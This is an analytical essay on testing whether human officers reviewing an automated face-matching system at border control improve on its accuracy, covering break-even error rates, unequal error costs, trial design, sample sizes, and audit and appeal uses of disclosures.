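A large gain in reviewers' accuracy can look like success even when they remain less accurate than the system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 volunteers judged 78 pairs of faces, saw a system's verdict on each pair and could then change their answers. The verdicts raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but the system was right 92.3% of the time. The published figures imply that the volunteers corrected roughly a quarter of the system's errors and overturned about 17% of its right answers.

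### The break-even point

Suppose an algorithm gets 20 of 1,000 pairs wrong, and officers correct half of those errors, leaving 10. If the officers also overturn 2% of the 980 right answers, they add about 20 new errors. The total is then about 30, more than the 20 the algorithm would have made alone.

If e is the algorithm's error rate, c the correction rate and v the overturning rate, then

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)v

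Review reduces the number of errors only if

v < c × e / (1 − e)

In this example the limit is 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1%. The limit gets stricter as the algorithm improves:

| Algorithm's errors per 1,000 pairs | Limit on overturning if officers correct 25% of errors | If they correct 50% | If they correct all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (the system in the experiment above) | 2.1% | 4.2% | 8.3% |
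| 20 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The volunteers in the experiment overturned about eight times as many right answers as they could have without lowering overall accuracy. If an algorithm makes one error per 1,000 pairs, even officers who caught every error would have to overturn fewer than one right answer in 1,000 to improve on its accuracy. The Sydney passport officers, working unaided, rejected 6% of valid photos.

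*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its model, people fail to allow for how much their own information overlaps with the AI's, so a good enough AI does better alone than with a person's help. People who combined the two sources perfectly would always add something. A disclosure could therefore help, but only if it improves how officers combine the algorithm's evidence with their own.

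### When one error costs more than the other

Counting errors gives equal weight to admitting an impostor and delaying a genuine traveller, but border agencies don't consider these equally bad. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 travellers are impostors, and the algorithm accepts two of them and rejects 18 genuine travellers. As before, officers review everyone, correct half of the algorithm's errors and overturn 2% of its right answers.

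| | Algorithm alone | With officers |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors admitted | 2 | 1.2 |
| Genuine travellers stopped | 18 | 28.4 |
| All errors | 20 | 29.6 |

Officers prevent 0.84 impostor admissions on average and stop about 10 more genuine travellers. Not counting the officers' time, the review is worthwhile if admitting an impostor is more than about 12 times as bad as stopping a genuine traveller. Many agencies would accept that ratio. But if only one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor and all the rates stay the same, admitting an impostor has to be about 1,250 times as bad for the review to be worthwhile.

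The agency should choose this ratio before the trial. Otherwise it could pick whichever ratio favours the screen it has already bought.

The test should also report the rate of each type of error separately, along with sensitivity (d′) and response bias, to show whether officers have only become warier.

### A fair trial

The simplest trial compares two screens that differ in one disclosure, such as a verdict alone and the same verdict with a warning about image quality. An agency assigns officers to the screens at random and, unlike the Facewise researchers, changes nothing else. To test two disclosures, it could use four screens: one with neither disclosure, one with each alone, and one with both. Mishra and colleagues used this kind of design, which also shows whether one disclosure changes the effect of the other.

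Another group of officers could get a fake disclosure, such as a heat map from a different pair of faces. If the fake map changes officers' decisions as much as the real one does, the real one probably works by persuasion.

The trial should use the algorithm's real errors. Hua and colleagues used a network that made no mistakes on their photos, so they reversed six of its correct answers, choosing pairs close to the threshold. Real false matches can have much higher scores. A border agency could collect false matches as Edakoth and colleagues did, but with pictures from its own gates, and add siblings and other lookalikes.

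A standard face-matching test could be too easy. In the range with the highest scores, reviewers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues had a sensitivity of 1.24, compared with 1.64 to 1.75 on short versions of the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test. Hua and colleagues first ran their experiment with a short version of that test and found no significant effects. They suspect the volunteers did so well unaided that they had little room to improve.

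Impostors should also be rare in the test, because some of the experiments described earlier found that people miss more of them when they are rare. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested this with people who check IDs for a living. In their second experiment, 704 people compared videos of turning heads with passport photos. Participants' self-reported occupations included bar staff, police officers, security guards, and border and transport security officers. People were more likely to accept a fake ID when fakes made up 10% of the test than when they made up half, and this was largely true of professionals too. In earlier studies, this tendency had persisted despite extra time, warnings about errors and bursts of frequent mismatches.

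*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* found that passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists of possible matches a day did no better than students. This is a good reason to run cheap pilot studies on volunteers and drop the disclosures that fail. But officers may rely on the system more than volunteers do, so the final trial should use officers and, if possible, live travellers, as White and colleagues did in Sydney.

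Time pressure is harder to imitate. Hua and colleagues showed each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After seeing the system's verdict, people switched answers on 17.7% of pairs at two seconds and 14.8% at ten. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors at shorter viewing times, but there were only two errors at each time limit. The faces also disappeared before the verdict appeared, whereas an officer can look again. Hua and colleagues mention reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. A realistic trial would set a similar target for the whole check, including the document and any questions, and let officers decide how long to spend on the face.

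Officers should get no more feedback during the trial than they get at work. Weatherford and colleagues found that feedback changed people's response bias, so a trial with extra feedback could measure the effects of that feedback as well as those of the screen.

### How many impostors a trial needs

If officers face 300 impostors and catch them all, their true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 300 trials without a miss show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1%. This is the "Rule of 3" in the international standard for biometric testing (ISO/IEC, 2006).

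Making impostors rare greatly increases the number of travellers needed. The times below assume 11 seconds per comparison, the average on Facewise's plain screen.

| Share of impostors | Comparisons needed to include 300 | Total officer time |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 600 | 2 hours |
| One in ten | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| One in 1,000 | 300,000 | 920 hours |
| One in 330,000 (the rate US border officers detect) | 99 million | 300,000 hours |

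One in ten is a workable compromise, though far from realistic. A hundred officers could each judge 30 pairs, three of them with impostors.

The rule assumes that the answers are independent. If 30 officers all see the same ten impostors, the agency gets 300 answers but learns about only ten pairs of faces, and an eleventh impostor might fool everyone. The trial therefore needs many different impostors as well as many officers.

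Comparing two screens takes more data. Suppose a disclosure cuts the share of false matches that officers accept from 21% to 14%. A trial needs about 460 false matches per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. If a tenth of the pairs are false matches, each screen needs about 4,600 pairs. Facewise's officers made 5,840 judgements on each screen, so a trial this large is feasible, although using the same officers and faces repeatedly would increase the number needed.

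These 460 need to be impostors whom the algorithm accepted. When the algorithm has rejected an impostor, an officer can only agree or overturn a correct decision, so those cases don't measure how well officers correct false matches.

The overturning rate is much easier to measure. The other 4,140 pairs on each screen could all show genuine travellers whom the algorithm accepted. If officers wrongly stop about 1% of them, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

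Testing with impostors as rare as they are in practice has to happen at a working checkpoint. Once a disclosure has done well in the laboratory, the agency could send testers through with lookalikes' passports and add up the results over months, much like the covert tests that the US watchdog's staff recommended. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on reviewing software, proposes a similar check using planted faults. It also compares how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong, which can identify reviewers who never overrule a machine that makes mistakes and so aren't really reviewing it.

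### Appeals, audits and accountability

These trials measure only whether a disclosure helps the officer. A heat map that officers ignore might still help an auditor, or a traveller who contests a refusal. Failing to help the officer is therefore no reason to delete a disclosure.

The agency can save such a disclosure without showing it on the officer's screen. Phillips and Przybocki describe a company phone that unlocks by face and shows its user no explanation, but stores one for later security audits.

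*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers have the system's confidence, the main factors behind its answer and its limits when they decide. It also recommends that outcomes be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. But a page of details that officers have no time to read could make it easier to blame them for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

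Each of these other purposes needs its own test. For audits, the agency could collect past decisions that it now knows were right or wrong. It would give some auditors records with the disclosure and others records without it, then count how many wrong decisions each group found and how many right ones each group wrongly criticised. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends checking records for missing fields. TSA's units would do badly on this check because they don't record what happens after a failed match.

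To test whether a disclosure is useful in appeals, advisers could prepare mock cases for genuine travellers and impostors, some with the disclosure and some without, for experienced adjudicators to decide. A useful disclosure would increase the share of genuine travellers who win by more than it increases the share of impostors who do.

To test accountability, the agency could give two investigators the same records of mistakes and ask them separately what caused each one and who could have prevented it. If they often disagree, the records probably lack something important, such as the officer's first answer, what the screen showed or how long the officer had to decide.

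Accurate explanations matter even more in auditing, because an auditor who believes a plausible but false one may fix the wrong fault at every gate.

An agency may also want officers to write down their own reasons. Phillips and colleagues cite research in which putting reasons into words interfered with people's judgements. The agency should therefore test the form as carefully as the screen, for example by comparing officers who write their reasons before deciding, after deciding or not at all.
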